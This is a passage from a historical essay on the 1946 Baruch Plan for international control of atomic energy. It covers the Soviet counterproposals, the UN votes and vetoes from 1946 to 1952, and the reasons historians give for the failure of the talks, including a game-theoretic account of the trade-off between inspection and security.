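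The change in the wording on plants was less important. On the day of the speech, the Australian foreign minister cabled its essential parts to his government (Evatt 1946, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). His text includes a sentence, missing from the Atomic Archive's copy, under which the Authority would "control and operate" all plants producing fissile material in dangerous quantities. A government might have kept title to a building while the Authority had custody of it and owned everything made inside. The host's army could have seized the plant just as easily under either arrangement.

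Baruch kept the idea of spreading plants around the world but did not repeat the consultants' argument from strategic balance. He relied on punishment to deter countries from seizing the plants.

The priority given to raw materials came from the consultants. Barnard and colleagues had called control of them "the first job that the Authority must undertake", which is firmer than Baruch's "one of its earliest purposes". The idea of stages also came from the consultants. According to the State Department's record of a meeting in August, Baruch himself pointed out that stages were deeply embedded in their report.

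### When the United States would give up its bombs

Baruch attached conditions to the end of American bomb production, which Acheson's committee had left undated. Governments would first have to agree on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation, and set up punishments for breaking its rules. Then three things would follow:

1. The manufacture of atomic bombs would stop.
2. The treaty would determine how to dispose of existing bombs.
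3. The Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

Wu summarises this as an end to production once the Authority was established, which makes the offer sound more generous than it was. The consultants had expected the Authority to take years to become fully operational, and under Baruch's terms the United States could have kept making bombs during that time. Baruch did not say who would decide that the system was working.

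The third item looks odd, because the Authority could hardly run plants before it knew how to build them. Baruch addressed this later in the speech by promising to release information in steps, as the Authority needed it.

The plan made punishment without a veto a condition of American disarmament. If the Soviet Union accepted every mine survey and inspection but refused to give up its veto over penalties, the United States could keep making bombs. In July Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

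### The five offences

Baruch asked for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for:

1. illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
2. illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one;
3. seizing a plant or other property that belonged to the Authority or was under its licence;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
5. creating or running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

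The third offence is hard to reconcile with the looser language on ownership. A government that took back a plant it still held title to could argue that the plant neither belonged to the Authority nor was licensed by it. The government would probably still be guilty of the second and fifth offences, because it would be holding fissile material and running a dangerous plant without permission.

The offences vary greatly in seriousness. The list could cover both dropping a bomb on a city and turning back a party of geologists, which could count as wilful interference. Baruch left the severity of the penalties to the negotiating governments. The American delegation's third memorandum to the Commission, dated 12 July, classed all five offences as serious threats to peace and left the Security Council to decide on a response. The Authority could rule on lesser breaches itself, and the Council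 could enforce those rulings by a procedural vote, to which the veto did not apply.

Baruch also suggested punishing individuals, on the principles that the four victorious powers were applying to German leaders at Nuremberg. A minister or plant director who ordered a seizure might face trial, but only if someone could arrest him.

### The argument for removing the veto

Baruch's argument had three premises:

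1. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in 12 months or less.
2. This left too little time for an extended debate about what to do.
3. A permanent member that broke the treaty could use its veto to shield itself from punishment.

He concluded that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

The first two premises are reasons to decide quickly, regardless of who decides. Delegates voting by majority could still spend months arguing over the evidence, while a veto can end the discussion in an afternoon. If speed had been the main problem, a deadline would have helped more than a new voting rule. The case for removing the veto rests mostly on the third premise, which would be just as strong if making a bomb took five years.

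Baruch's conclusion could mean that only the violator would lose its veto, in which case an ally with a permanent seat could still protect it. It could also mean that all five permanent members, including the United States, would lose their vetoes on these questions. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* supports the second reading, reporting that Baruch wanted simple majority rule.

This was a large change for Washington, which in 1945 had insisted on the veto so that other countries could not order American forces into action. The July memorandum defended the exception by arguing that states would accept it freely when they signed the treaty and that it covered only atomic energy.

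### Did the veto matter?

Acheson, the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann and the secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace, thought that removing the veto over punishment, as Baruch insisted, would have little practical value. If a great power seized a plant to make bombs, the others would have to decide whether to go to war. They could go to war whatever the Security Council's voting rule, and winning a vote would not make the war less terrible.

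The consultants had made a similar assumption. While they were drafting their report, one of them imagined that the ruler of "Ruritania" sent soldiers to seize a plant and remove the denaturant from its fuel. The ruler would need about a year to make a bomb. In the meantime, the other members of the Authority, after getting no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, would go to war without needing a UN vote. They would use conventional weapons and attack the plant first.

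Wallace wrote to Truman on 23 July that the veto question was "irrelevant and should never have been raised" (*Wallace Again*, Papers Past). He thought the most important issue was an agreed sequence of steps towards international control (Wallace, 1946, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*). The letter appeared in the press in September, and Truman soon demanded Wallace's resignation. In October Baruch accused Wallace of "misinformation or complete distortion", and Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had created the impasse (notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*).

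Baruch's side had a good reply. Governments that are able to act may not be willing to, and a rule agreed in advance might make them more willing. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Hancock described a talk with Oppenheimer on 5 April 1946. Oppenheimer seemed confident that Americans would act quickly if a foreign country broke the rules, but Hancock doubted it. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, and the other powers had not even prepared.

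A rule agreed in advance could also make action more legitimate. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", but a government that seizes a plant on its own territory has not yet attacked anyone. If its neighbours bombed the plant without the Security Council's approval, they might look like the aggressors, and cautious governments might refuse to help them. A treaty that authorised punishment would give those governments a legal basis for joining in, and the violator would know this beforehand.

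How much a prior rule deters a ruler depends on how willing other states already are to fight. Suppose he counts a successful seizure as a gain of 1 and an attack by other states as a loss of 4. He gains on average if the chance of an attack is below 20 per cent. A rule that raises that chance from 15 to 25 per cent deters him. If the other states are so reluctant that the rule raises it only from 2 to 5 per cent, he still goes ahead.

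A war against the Soviet Union would probably have been closer to the second case. Hancock's own example supports this, because he doubted that even official confirmation of German and Japanese rearmament would have led the United States to fight. A voting rule could have removed an excuse for doing nothing but could not have made governments willing to start another world war. It would have helped more against a weaker state with a protector among the permanent members, because other governments could have punished that state at much lower risk.

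The July memorandum also suggested that the treaty might widen the meaning of "armed attack" to include certain preliminary steps. If seizing a plant counted as one of them, other states could invoke self-defence without waiting for the Council. This would provide some of the same legitimacy without a fight over the veto. But each government would judge the facts for itself, so a false accusation could start a war.

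The critics had the better argument about the case that worried Washington most, a violation by the Soviet Union. Baruch was right that prior agreement has value, but he asked Moscow for a concession that would have made little difference in that case. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, rejected it five days after the speech. Some American officials also thought the timing was poor. Doyle (1946), a State Department official, advised Acheson that it was unwise to take up enforcement at all while delegates were still exploring what an international authority would do.

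### Who would punish, and on what evidence

Baruch did not say in his speech which body would impose the penalties. The July memorandum gave the decision to the Security Council, but the Council had no troops of its own, and governments had yet to agree on the forces they were required to provide under the Charter. The American army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946 and was down to about 1.4 million on active duty by the end of June.

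The threat of punishment would also have weakened as the plan progressed. American bombs could have backed it during the transition. Once the United States had given them up, there would have been no atomic weapons to use against a violator, because the consultants had not envisaged an international stockpile. The other states would have had to fight a conventional war or rely on the slower protection of strategic balance.

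Baruch also named no court to establish guilt and set no standard of proof. Soldiers occupying a plant would be easy to identify, but the fourth offence, wilful interference, depended on intent, which the consultants had tried to keep out of the matter. If a government closed a mountain road to the Authority's geologists and blamed an unsafe bridge, someone would have to decide whether it was lying, and quickly if punishment was to be immediate. The main trial at Nuremberg, Baruch's model for punishing individuals, had opened in November 1945 and was still going on when he spoke.

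## The Soviet counterproposal and the United Nations negotiations, 1946 to 1952

Gromyko answered Baruch on 19 June 1946 with a draft treaty of eight articles and no international owner. Potyarkin and Kortunov (1986), in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament*, reprint the text, under which states would promise:

1. never to use atomic weapons;
2. to prohibit making and storing them;
3. to destroy all finished and unfinished weapons within three months of the treaty's entry into force;
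4. to pass laws within six months that punished violators severely.

The draft defined any violation as a very grave crime against humanity but created no body to look for violations. It would take effect once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members of the Council, had ratified it. The permanent members would keep their veto unchanged.

The United States would therefore have had to destroy its bombs up to three months before other governments had to make building one a crime. But the draft did not cover mines, plants or fissile material, so the plants at Oak Ridge could have kept running. Even after destroying its bombs, the United States would have been closer than any other country to making new ones.

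Some delegates thought the draft left punishment entirely to national courts. Gromyko told a private meeting in late July that they had misread it and that the Council could impose sanctions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. But any permanent member could still have vetoed those sanctions, and without inspectors the Council would have depended on national intelligence services to learn of a violation.

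### Controls first or disarmament first

If Gromyko's treaty had taken effect on 1 January 1947, the United States would have destroyed its bombs by the end of March. If the Soviet programme had then continued in secret and kept to its actual timetable, it would have produced a bomb in August 1949, which might have been the only one in the world. The Americans could have guarded against this by secretly keeping or rebuilding some of their bombs, but that would have broken the treaty.

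The American sequence, with surveys first and disarmament at an unspecified date, looked just as dangerous to the Soviet government. If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, the Americans would have kept their bombs and learned where Soviet uranium was. Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, later said that inspectors would give American commanders a complete map of military targets.

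Each side was right about the risk in the other's proposal. Alexander Cadogan, the British delegate, conceded in August 1949 that there might be logic in putting the ban first, but argued that countries with atomic weapons would still need protection before they gave them up, according to the summary records in the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949). The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, replied that without a ban there would be nothing to control. The American delegate, John Hickerson, disagreed, saying that governments would want controls even in a world with no atomic weapons, in case someone invented them.

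Gromyko made his fullest case for an early ban in February 1947, in a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He argued that a system of control would take time to work out even if the talks went smoothly, but that governments could agree on a ban at once, which would make the remaining questions easier. He pointed out that governments had already outlawed gas and bacteriological warfare, so they could do the same for a weapon that was even more dangerous to civilians.

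The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was a weaker precedent than Gromyko suggested. It prohibited the use of gas in war but let governments keep their stocks, so a country that feared a gas attack could still threaten to retaliate with gas. The protocol supports his first promise, not to use the bomb, but gives little support to his third, to destroy existing bombs, because a country that kept its word under his draft would have had no bombs to retaliate with.

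The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records a story that Dmitri Manuilsky, the Ukrainian delegate, told in June 1948 to mock the American demand for control before a ban. In the story, Chicago decides to stop the slaughter of cattle, and its butchers reply that the city must first control the ore used to make their knives and only then consider a ban. Manuilsky argued that uranium ore is harmless until people decide to make bombs from it, so a treaty should forbid making bombs. But Chicago could enforce its ban by sending police to the slaughterhouses. The Americans wanted to control the ore because a government could assemble a bomb in a closed laboratory, where outsiders might never see it.

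### The scientific committee and Molotov's offer

With political negotiations deadlocked, the UN Atomic Energy Commission turned to whether control was technically possible. A scientific and technical committee that included Soviet experts studied the question. It found no scientific reason to think that effective control was technically impossible, and did not address the political question. The catalogue entry for the Commission's *Report of the Chairman of the Scientific and Technical Committee* (1946) dates these findings to 27 September. The *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Commission adopted the committee's conclusion that uranium and thorium play a unique role in atomic energy. This settled the physical basis for controlling raw materials but left open who should own them.

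The Soviet position on inspection began to change that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the delegation's position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov's speech to the General Assembly on 29 October still focused on banning the bomb. He attacked the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

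American delegates objected that Molotov's proposals left out international control. On 7 November he asked Stalin for permission to add permanent control, with special inspection bodies, within the framework of the Security Council, and Stalin approved two days later. On 14 December the General Assembly called for one or more treaties that would combine control and inspection with a ban on atomic weapons.

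Each side could claim that the resolution supported its position. Gromyko stressed its call for an urgent ban and its statement that control would fall within the framework of the Security Council, where the veto applied. The Americans wrote "within the framework of the United Nations" into their own text, which left more room for an agency that the Council could not block.

### The vote of 30 December 1946

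Baruch submitted his recommendations for the Commission's first report on 5 December and pressed for a decision by the end of the year. The Commission voted on 30 December. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that ten members voted in favour and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The ten were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands.

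In the debate, Gromyko objected that removing the veto over punishment contradicted the UN Charter, but he accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses to show how much the members agreed on, but did not press the idea. Poland's delegate, Oscar Lange, praised the work on basic issues but abstained because the five great powers had not agreed.

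The vote that month took place in the Commission, where no member had a veto, and the Soviet delegate did not vote against the report. Many accounts wrongly say that the Soviet Union vetoed the Baruch Plan in the Security Council. The Council debated the report early in 1947 and in March, after Baruch had resigned, asked for a second one.

The plan that the Commission adopted replaced the Atomic Development Authority, which Baruch had proposed in June, with an international control agency. The agency would manage the plants that made fissile material and oversee the other stages through accounting, inspection, supervision and licensing, but the report left the question of ownership for later. The report kept the ban on using a veto to protect a violator, and added that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence.

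### The Soviet inspection scheme of June 1947

The Soviet Union set out its own system of control on 11 June 1947, in a text that Potyarkin and Kortunov also reprint. An International Control Commission, with the same member states as the UN Atomic Energy Commission, would periodically send inspectors to mines and to plants that made atomic materials or energy. The inspectors could enter any of these sites, read its records, check its stocks, weigh and analyse samples, and demand explanations from governments. If they suspected a violation, they could carry out special inspections.

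The Soviet scheme addressed some of the criticism of Gromyko's first draft. It also gave the inspectors their own laboratories to keep up with new discoveries, a need the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had emphasised. Under an amendment Moscow proposed in February and later widened, inspection of mines and plants would begin together as soon as the treaties took effect. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko complained that the Americans had a detailed programme for mines but would give no date for controls on their own plants.

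States would still have owned and run everything. Suppose inspectors visit an enrichment plant in January, find its accounts in order, and plan to return in April. The government can start diverting material as soon as they leave, in a plant that it operates legally with a trained national staff. The inspectors could return sooner only if they had grounds for suspicion. If they found a diversion, they could only recommend that the Security Council punish the government.

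Most members of the Commission thought continuous international operation would solve this problem, because managers who worked in the plant every day would see changes that a visitor might miss.

### Ownership and quotas in the majority plan

The Commission's second report, of September 1947, proposed that the agency own uranium and thorium from the moment miners took them out of the ground, though it would not have to own the mines. It would also own the fissile material and the plants that produced it. In the United Nations' record of the 1949 talks, Hickerson explained that the agency would hold materials and dangerous plants in trust for all the signatory states. As trustee, it would have legal title but could not treat the property as its own.

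The majority also wanted to limit the agency's discretion. If its directors could decide where to build plants, they might favour their friends or deprive a rival of electricity. The treaty itself would therefore fix quotas for each country's share of production and of dangerous plants, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had proposed that the charter fix the strategic balance.

Such shares would have been hard to negotiate. Suppose countries A and B have equal populations, but A uses five times as much electricity. B would get 50 of every 100 tonnes of reactor fuel if they divided it by population, but only about 17 if they divided it by electricity use. The formula for sharing out plants would also have affected the strategic balance.

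As another safeguard, the majority wanted to keep dangerous stocks small by producing only as much fissile material as existing installations needed. Yakov Malik, who replaced Tsarapkin in the 1949 talks, argued that this would favour the United States, saying he had heard of no such installations in Britain, Canada or France. He overlooked their research reactors, but no country yet had an atomic power station. Latecomers had reason to fear that a rule based on existing demand would keep them behind.

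At the General Assembly's session in Paris in the autumn of 1948, Vyshinsky said that agreed quotas of raw materials and fuel for each country would make international ownership unnecessary and offer a way out of the deadlock. He also objected that an international owner would deny states' sovereignty and could paralyse their economic development.

Moscow's private instructions were much less enthusiastic about quotas. A directive from November 1948, found in Stalin's papers and marked "approved", told Soviet delegates to discuss quotas only in an exploratory way and to find out what the other powers wanted. The Digital Archive's *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948) gives the reasoning:

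- Quotas would make no sense before a ban, because they did not stop anyone from using atomic energy for war.
- They would give the other side a reason to demand an international control body, which would become an Anglo-American tool against the Soviet Union.
- They would not remove the proposal for an international owner, so it was a mistake to see them as a weapon against it.

The last instruction ruled out using quotas as Vyshinsky had in Paris. A Western government that accepted his public offer would therefore have faced Soviet negotiators who were under orders not to commit themselves. The directive does not show that Moscow would have refused quotas after a ban, since its objection was to quotas agreed beforehand.

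### The veto of June 1948

In May 1948 the Commission's third report announced a deadlock and proposed suspending the work. The American government wanted the Security Council to deal with the report before Ukraine took the chair in July, followed by the Soviet Union in August. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948) sets out a plan to use the debate to show that the majority plan was sound and the Soviet one inadequate, ahead of a wider debate in the General Assembly.

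American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to vote in favour and prepared for a veto. If one came, a friendly delegation would introduce a second, very short resolution that only sent the reports to the Assembly. The Americans would argue that this resolution was procedural and so not subject to the veto. They also worried about a "double veto", in which the Soviet Union would first veto the finding that the question was procedural and then veto the resolution itself.

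The Council voted on 22 June. Nine members supported the resolution approving the majority plan, but the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it, and the Soviet vote was a formal veto. Canada then introduced the short resolution, which passed with nine votes. The Soviet Union and Ukraine abstained, so the Council avoided an argument about the double veto.

The Soviet Union did veto the majority plan in the Council, but about eighteen months later than is usually claimed. The vetoed resolution would have approved the Commission's reports as the basis for control. Even if it had passed, governments would still have had to write and ratify a treaty before any agency could own a plant.

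On 4 November the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, approved the main findings of the first report and the specific proposals of the second. Its resolution, *Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), called them the "necessary basis" for effective control. It also expressed deep concern at the impasse, told the Commission to resume work, and asked the five permanent members and Canada to look for a basis for agreement.

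| Date | Body | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1946 | UN Atomic Energy Commission | First report | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 September 1947 | UN Atomic Energy Commission | Second report | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 May 1948 | UN Atomic Energy Commission | Third report | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Approve the majority plan | 9 | 2 (vetoed) | 0 |
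| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Send the reports to the Assembly | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | Approve the majority plan | 40 | 6 | 4 |

### What smaller states wanted

These majorities included governments with reservations. India's delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, wanted the Assembly to approve the plan only "in substance". She asked why an international agency should own the raw materials of atomic energy while oil remained in private hands without international control. India thought full inspection and control of production would be enough.

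Canada's delegate, General Andrew McNaughton, and Hector McNeil of Britain answered such objections. McNeil said international cooperation had always required states to give up some sovereign rights. Both men said countries such as Canada and the United States would have the most to contribute. This was a fair reply to the charge that the plan exploited poorer countries, but it did not address Pandit's point about oil. India had large thorium deposits, and the plan would have given an outside body ownership of the thorium mined from them.

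Sweden's delegate, Rickard Sandler, raised a different complaint in 1948. He told a committee of the UN General Assembly that the Commission had never drafted a treaty, although that was part of its task. The only draft came from the Soviet side. A small state could not learn from several hundred pages of findings exactly what it would have to sign, or when the great powers would disarm.

### After the Soviet test

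The six governments that the Assembly had asked to consult met on 9 August 1949. The Soviet Union had dropped its demand that the ban come first, and proposed that the treaties on prohibition and control take effect at the same time. This brought the two sides' formal positions closer, but the majority still wanted to introduce control in stages and complete the ban only at the end, while the Soviet Union wanted every mine and plant under inspection from the start.

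Malik charged that the United States could prolong the stages as long as it liked. Hickerson replied that the UN Atomic Energy Commission would decide by majority vote when each stage was over, so the United States could not delay the process alone. He was right about the rule, but the same majority had supported the American position in every important vote since 1946, and the Soviet Union had no reason to expect it to press the United States to move faster.

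The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The delegates did not mention it until their ninth meeting, when the chairman remarked on the omission. Cadogan called their silence absurd. He hoped the test might help, because no delegation now had to take another's technical information on trust, and Soviet experts could explain in detail why they thought inspection was sufficient. Malik answered that the Baruch Plan had rested on an illusion of monopoly, and asked the Americans for new proposals. Hickerson had already asked whether Moscow would negotiate only on the basis of national ownership, and was still waiting for an answer.

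The test made the obligations more equal. In the UN General Assembly that November, a defender of the majority plan promised that nuclear fuel would be removed from American and Soviet weapons at exactly the same moment. Each government would now have to trust that the other had declared all its weapons, and inspectors could not easily determine how much fissile material a plant had produced before they arrived.

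The Commission suspended its own work in July 1949, and the talks ended in January 1950, when the Soviet delegate walked out in protest at the Chinese Nationalists' presence. In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed gradually disclosing and verifying all armed forces and weapons. They kept the majority plan as the basis for atomic control unless someone devised a system at least as effective. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal and again called for a ban on atomic weapons.

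On 11 January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the UN Atomic Energy Commission and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission, which also dealt with conventional forces. The next day the Soviet Union offered to accept permanent inspection in place of periodic visits. That would have ended the periods without inspection between visits, but governments would still have owned the plants and the fissile material inside them.

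## Why the 1946 plans failed

By January 1952 the two sides had argued for more than five years without agreeing on who should own uranium mines. Historians have blamed Stalin, the American attachment to the bomb, the order of the stages, the risks of inspection, and politics in Washington. These explanations overlap, but they differ on whether a better plan could have worked. A different order of stages might have kept the talks going if that was Stalin's main objection, but the wording of the American offer hardly mattered if he would have refused any offer.

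### Stalin's intentions

Stalin ordered his crash programme to build the bomb months before any detailed American plan existed. Zaidi and Dafoe, who rely on historians of the Soviet programme, write that Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb or an arms race. He expected to catch up or to compensate with conventional forces, and he opposed letting foreign missions work inside the Soviet Union.

In September 1945 Stalin would not give way on Eastern Europe, but he had not given up on dealing with the Americans. While Molotov met the other foreign ministers in London, Stalin cabled him to concede nothing on Romania and not to worry if the conference ended without decisions. Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, argues that Stalin became "extra pushy and tough" because he thought this would devalue the American bomb. But the cables that Pechatnov quotes from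 those days are about Romania, Italy and the Italian colonies, so the connection with the bomb is Pechatnov's inference. That same week Stalin favoured sending Marshal Georgy Zhukov to the United States, because a refusal might offend Truman.

The cables of autumn 1946 deal with atomic energy directly. Skobeltsyn's letter of 12 October, which also went to the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria, urged the Soviet Union to replace its "passive defense" with a more active stance. Sixteen days later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved Molotov's request to add inspection, commenting only that atomic inspection should be separate from inspection of other arms because it would be permanent and the other temporary.

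That comment could have come from a man who took permanent control seriously. Skobeltsyn's letter suggests a less hopeful reading, because he worried about how the Soviet position looked. He also expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice. The historian David Holloway, in his essay for the Wilson Center, concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but that this does not show they wanted an agreement or thought one possible. A leader who was building a bomb and wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly had good reason to attack the Baruch Plan and offer a coherent alternative.

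Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his. If Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, no offer could have succeeded, but if he wanted it because he expected Truman to keep his, a believable offer to disarm might have changed his mind. Gromyko's remarks are consistent with both possibilities, and they are the recollections of a diplomat who had worked under close instructions.

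Stalin would very probably have rejected any plan that stopped his programme while the United States still had bombs. There is much less evidence about how he would have responded to a plan under which both countries stopped together, because Washington never offered him one.

### The value of the American monopoly

Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing heavily on Gregg Herken's history *The Winning Weapon*, write that many officials believed the American atomic monopoly gave them diplomatic leverage, however briefly it lasted. These officials also thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, since the American army was shrinking. Groves held that the country could give up its bombs only once there was an enforceable way to outlaw war.

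Few of these officials looked more than a decade ahead, and many expected to keep the monopoly for most of that time. One early war plan, Pincher, assumed that it would probably last until 1956. A joke in Washington was that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Anyone who expected the monopoly to last had little reason to exchange it for an untried international authority.

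Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. Herken, Barton Bernstein and others find that officials hoped to use the bomb as a bargaining lever, which even discussing international control would weaken. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko stress that Baruch and others wanted Moscow to take the blame if the talks failed. Shane Maddock goes further and treats the Baruch Plan as a propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it once had and was negotiating only for propaganda.

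Some evidence counts against the harsher versions. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan, as Bernstein and Herken both accept. Craig and Radchenko think that Truman was at first more inclined to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life. Truman also made a private approach through the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith. Dekanozov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, reported in *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin* (Dekanozov, 1946) that Smith had discussed atomic control with the president twice and wanted to explain his views to Stalin in person. Smith offered to take Stalin's answer back to Truman, but Dekanozov replied that Stalin was on holiday.

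A confidential message of this kind is hard to explain as propaganda, although Smith may only have been probing. According to the physics organisation AIP, Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, published in December 2025, makes new claims about Truman's relationship with atomic weapons.

American reluctance is therefore well documented for the early and middle stages of the plan. Nobody can know whether a later president would have handed over the last bombs, because the process never reached its first stage. Meanwhile, Stalin could cite American bomb production as a reason to build his own, and American officials could cite Soviet conduct as a reason to keep theirs.

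### Wallace's two cards

In a July 1946 letter to Truman, Henry Wallace compared the negotiations to a card game. He wrote, in a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote from Herken, that the Soviet Union had only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers, and bases covering half the globe. Yet the Baruch Plan asked Moscow to show both cards at once, after which Washington would decide "whether we want to continue to play the game".

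The complaint is that the United States could have backed out of the plan more easily than the Soviet Union. If the talks had collapsed after the survey of raw materials, the United States would still have had its bombs and factories, but foreign geologists would already have known where the Soviet Union's uranium was. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have walked away partway through and lost very little. In its first detailed attack on the plan, the Communist Party newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs for most of the process.

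Wallace also asked Truman to imagine the positions reversed, with Russia holding the bomb and air bases within a thousand miles of the American coast. Wallace found little support in the cabinet. In his diary for 17 September (Truman Library, 1946), Truman wrote that every other member had approved the instructions to Byrnes on foreign policy that summer. He had told his staff that Wallace had sent him "a great political document".

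Wallace somewhat overstated his case, because the Americans would also have disclosed technical knowledge in the early stages and could not have taken it back. According to Papers Past, he also conceded that Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up. If so, a fairer sequence would only have made stalling more comfortable.

The stages could still have been ordered differently. In December 1945 the State Department drafted a plan, named after the officials Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, that allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. A more equal version might have stopped American bomb production on the day the first survey party entered the Soviet Union. The United States had only about seven bombs in January 1946, so a freeze would have been a real concession.

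To verify that freeze, however, Soviet inspectors would have had to learn how small the American stockpile was. The arsenal was more frightening while its size was secret, which was a bargaining advantage that Wallace left out. The United States therefore also had something to lose from inspection.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a general theory around this difficulty. Their model has two states. B can arm in secret, and A can monitor B and respond. The argument runs as follows:

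1. Without an agreement, B arms, because a stronger B can demand better terms in their disputes. A must then put up with this, join an arms race, or attack.
2. An agreement saves the cost of arming and fighting. A can use part of the saving to reward B for staying unarmed, and can withdraw the reward if it catches B cheating.
3. B will comply only if it is likely enough to be caught. This sets a minimum level of monitoring.
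4. Monitoring also shows A where B's forces and factories are, which improves A's chances in a war. Beyond some level, A would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. This sets the maximum that B can safely allow.
5. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible.

A simple calculation, which ignores the lower value of future gains, shows where the minimum comes from. Suppose a year of secret work costs B 1 unit and has a 20 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 30. The expected gain is 0.2 × 30 − 1, or 5. Suppose the agreement also brings B rewards worth 10, which B loses if inspectors catch it or if it succeeds, since the weapon then becomes known. If inspectors have a chance *p* of detecting work that has not yet succeeded, B's chance of losing the rewards is 0.2 + 0.8*p*. The expected loss, 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*), must be at least 5 to deter B, so *p* must be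 at least 37.5 per cent.

Suppose that inspections with a 30 per cent chance of detection would already show A enough targets to make an attack worthwhile. B would refuse any monitoring above 30 per cent, and A would refuse anything below 37.5 per cent. If new procedures raised B's safe limit to 60 per cent, the two could agree on any level from 37.5 to 60 per cent.

In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except violations, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempted B was to cheat. B could accept enough inspection to make cheating hopeless, and would lose nothing by it. Fear of secret cheating is therefore not enough to explain why arms control fails, and B must also have something other than violations to hide.

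Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The most disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. They also find that the trade-off can ease. In the 1980s American negotiators devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

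The Soviet Union had a great deal to hide in 1946. American planners struggled to choose targets there because they had little intelligence, and a survey of mines and atomic plants would have supplied some of what they lacked. Wallace's letter mentioned a school of military thinking that favoured attacking Russia before it had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe name Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among the supporters of preventive force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. The government did not adopt such ideas, and the public did not want another war. But Stalin had reason to refuse foreign inspectors even if he thought an attack unlikely, because they would make one easier.

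American officials saw the same danger to the United States. In a 1951 report quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA observed that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". This is the earliest Cold War document Coe and Vaynman use, and they do not test their theory on the Baruch Plan. In their main model only one state can arm, whereas in 1946 the monitoring state already had the bomb. They get similar results when both sides can arm. Zaidi and Dafoe apply the argument to 1946 and find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied Washington without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

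International ownership would have affected both limits. Because the Acheson–Lilienthal plan made every national mine illegal, outsiders would have needed to learn less about each one, which would have lowered the minimum. But the Authority's staff would have known the site of every legal plant and travelled widely in search of ore, making the plan more dangerous for a state that relied on secrecy. Strategic balance would not have protected such a state, because a country that still had atomic bombs could have dropped them on plants whose locations everyone knew.

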